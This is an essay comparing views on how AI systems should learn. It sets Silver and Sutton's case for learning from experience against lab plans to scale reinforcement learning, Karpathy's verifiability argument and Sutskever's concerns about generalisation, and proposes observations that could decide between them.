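Silver and Sutton seem to disagree about where an AI's experience should come from. Sutton's big world argument is a reason to prefer learning from the real world over simulations.

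Shen and colleagues consider training language models without human text not yet practical, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero made only about 5 million attempts. In Go, by contrast, a random player wins half its games against another random player. Someone would therefore have to design an environment where an untrained model succeeds often enough to learn and where the easy successes lead towards something useful.

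### The laboratories: keep going

Researchers at the large companies mostly expect to combine pretraining with more reinforcement learning. The Decoder reports that many at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still believe language models can go a long way. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry was very early in scaling up reinforcement learning, since raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. In April 2026 Meta described its new training methods as giving "smooth, predictable gains" and said it had larger models in development.

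Their case rests on a record of steady improvement, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 strengthened it. But Amodei's remark describes the period when reinforcement learning cost almost nothing compared with pretraining. Ord's argument is about what happens after that, and a company can answer it only by publishing the gains and costs of much larger runs. These companies also sell the models whose prospects they describe.

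### Karpathy and Sutskever: the limits of checking and generalising

In late 2025 Andrej Karpathy proposed verifiability as the best guide to which work AI will automate soon. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward. On this view, more computing power makes models extremely good at mathematics and programming but leaves them uneven elsewhere, where progress depends on which skills carry over. Karpathy also thinks reinforcement learning wastes most of the information in each attempt, and he expects better ways of learning to replace much of it.

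Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, sees poor generalisation as the deeper problem. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but may do worse in a career than a talented student who practised for 100. He thinks the field needs new research ideas as well as larger runs, and he founded Safe Superintelligence to look for them. Self-play once attracted him because it turns computing power into learning without any data, but he now considers the usual kind, in which agents compete, too narrow because it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

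SPIRAL's gains in mathematics from self-play on simple games are some evidence that self-play can teach more than narrow skills, although the gains probably drew on abilities from pretraining. Other evidence on generalisation is more mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. If the problems had taught a general skill, both models should have improved on those tasks.

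Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has also left to start a company, Core Automation. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks models need to learn continuously, because people have no separate period for learning. But this view is compatible with expecting pretraining on human text to remain the starting point.

### Observations that would separate these views

Several systems have already learned something useful outside games without human text, so another such result would not settle the question. DeepMind's plasma controller learned entirely in simulation, but its designers had written down the physics and the goal, and it can do only one job. The Silver and Sutton thesis requires a system that picks up abilities its designers did not build into the simulator and then uses them somewhere else. For example, an agent might work out the idea of a controlled experiment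 in one simulated laboratory and apply it in a real one. If Ineffable Intelligence achieved something like this, it would be much stronger evidence than another superhuman game program.

The laboratories and Karpathy disagree about what the next large increase in compute will achieve. A company could test this by training the same pretrained model with 1, 10 and 100 units of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then having experts judge its contracts, essays and business plans without knowing which version wrote them. If that work improved along with the mathematics scores, training on checkable tasks would be enough for much more than Karpathy expects. If only the mathematics improved, developers would need a separate source of rewards for everything else.

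Researchers could test Sutskever's complaint by measuring how much practice a model needs in a subject it has not trained on, compared with a person starting from a similar level. If larger training runs improve generalisation, the model should need less practice. Testing Sutton's approach would take longer, because an agent would have to learn from its work for a year and then repeat tasks from its first month to show whether it still does them as well as it did then.
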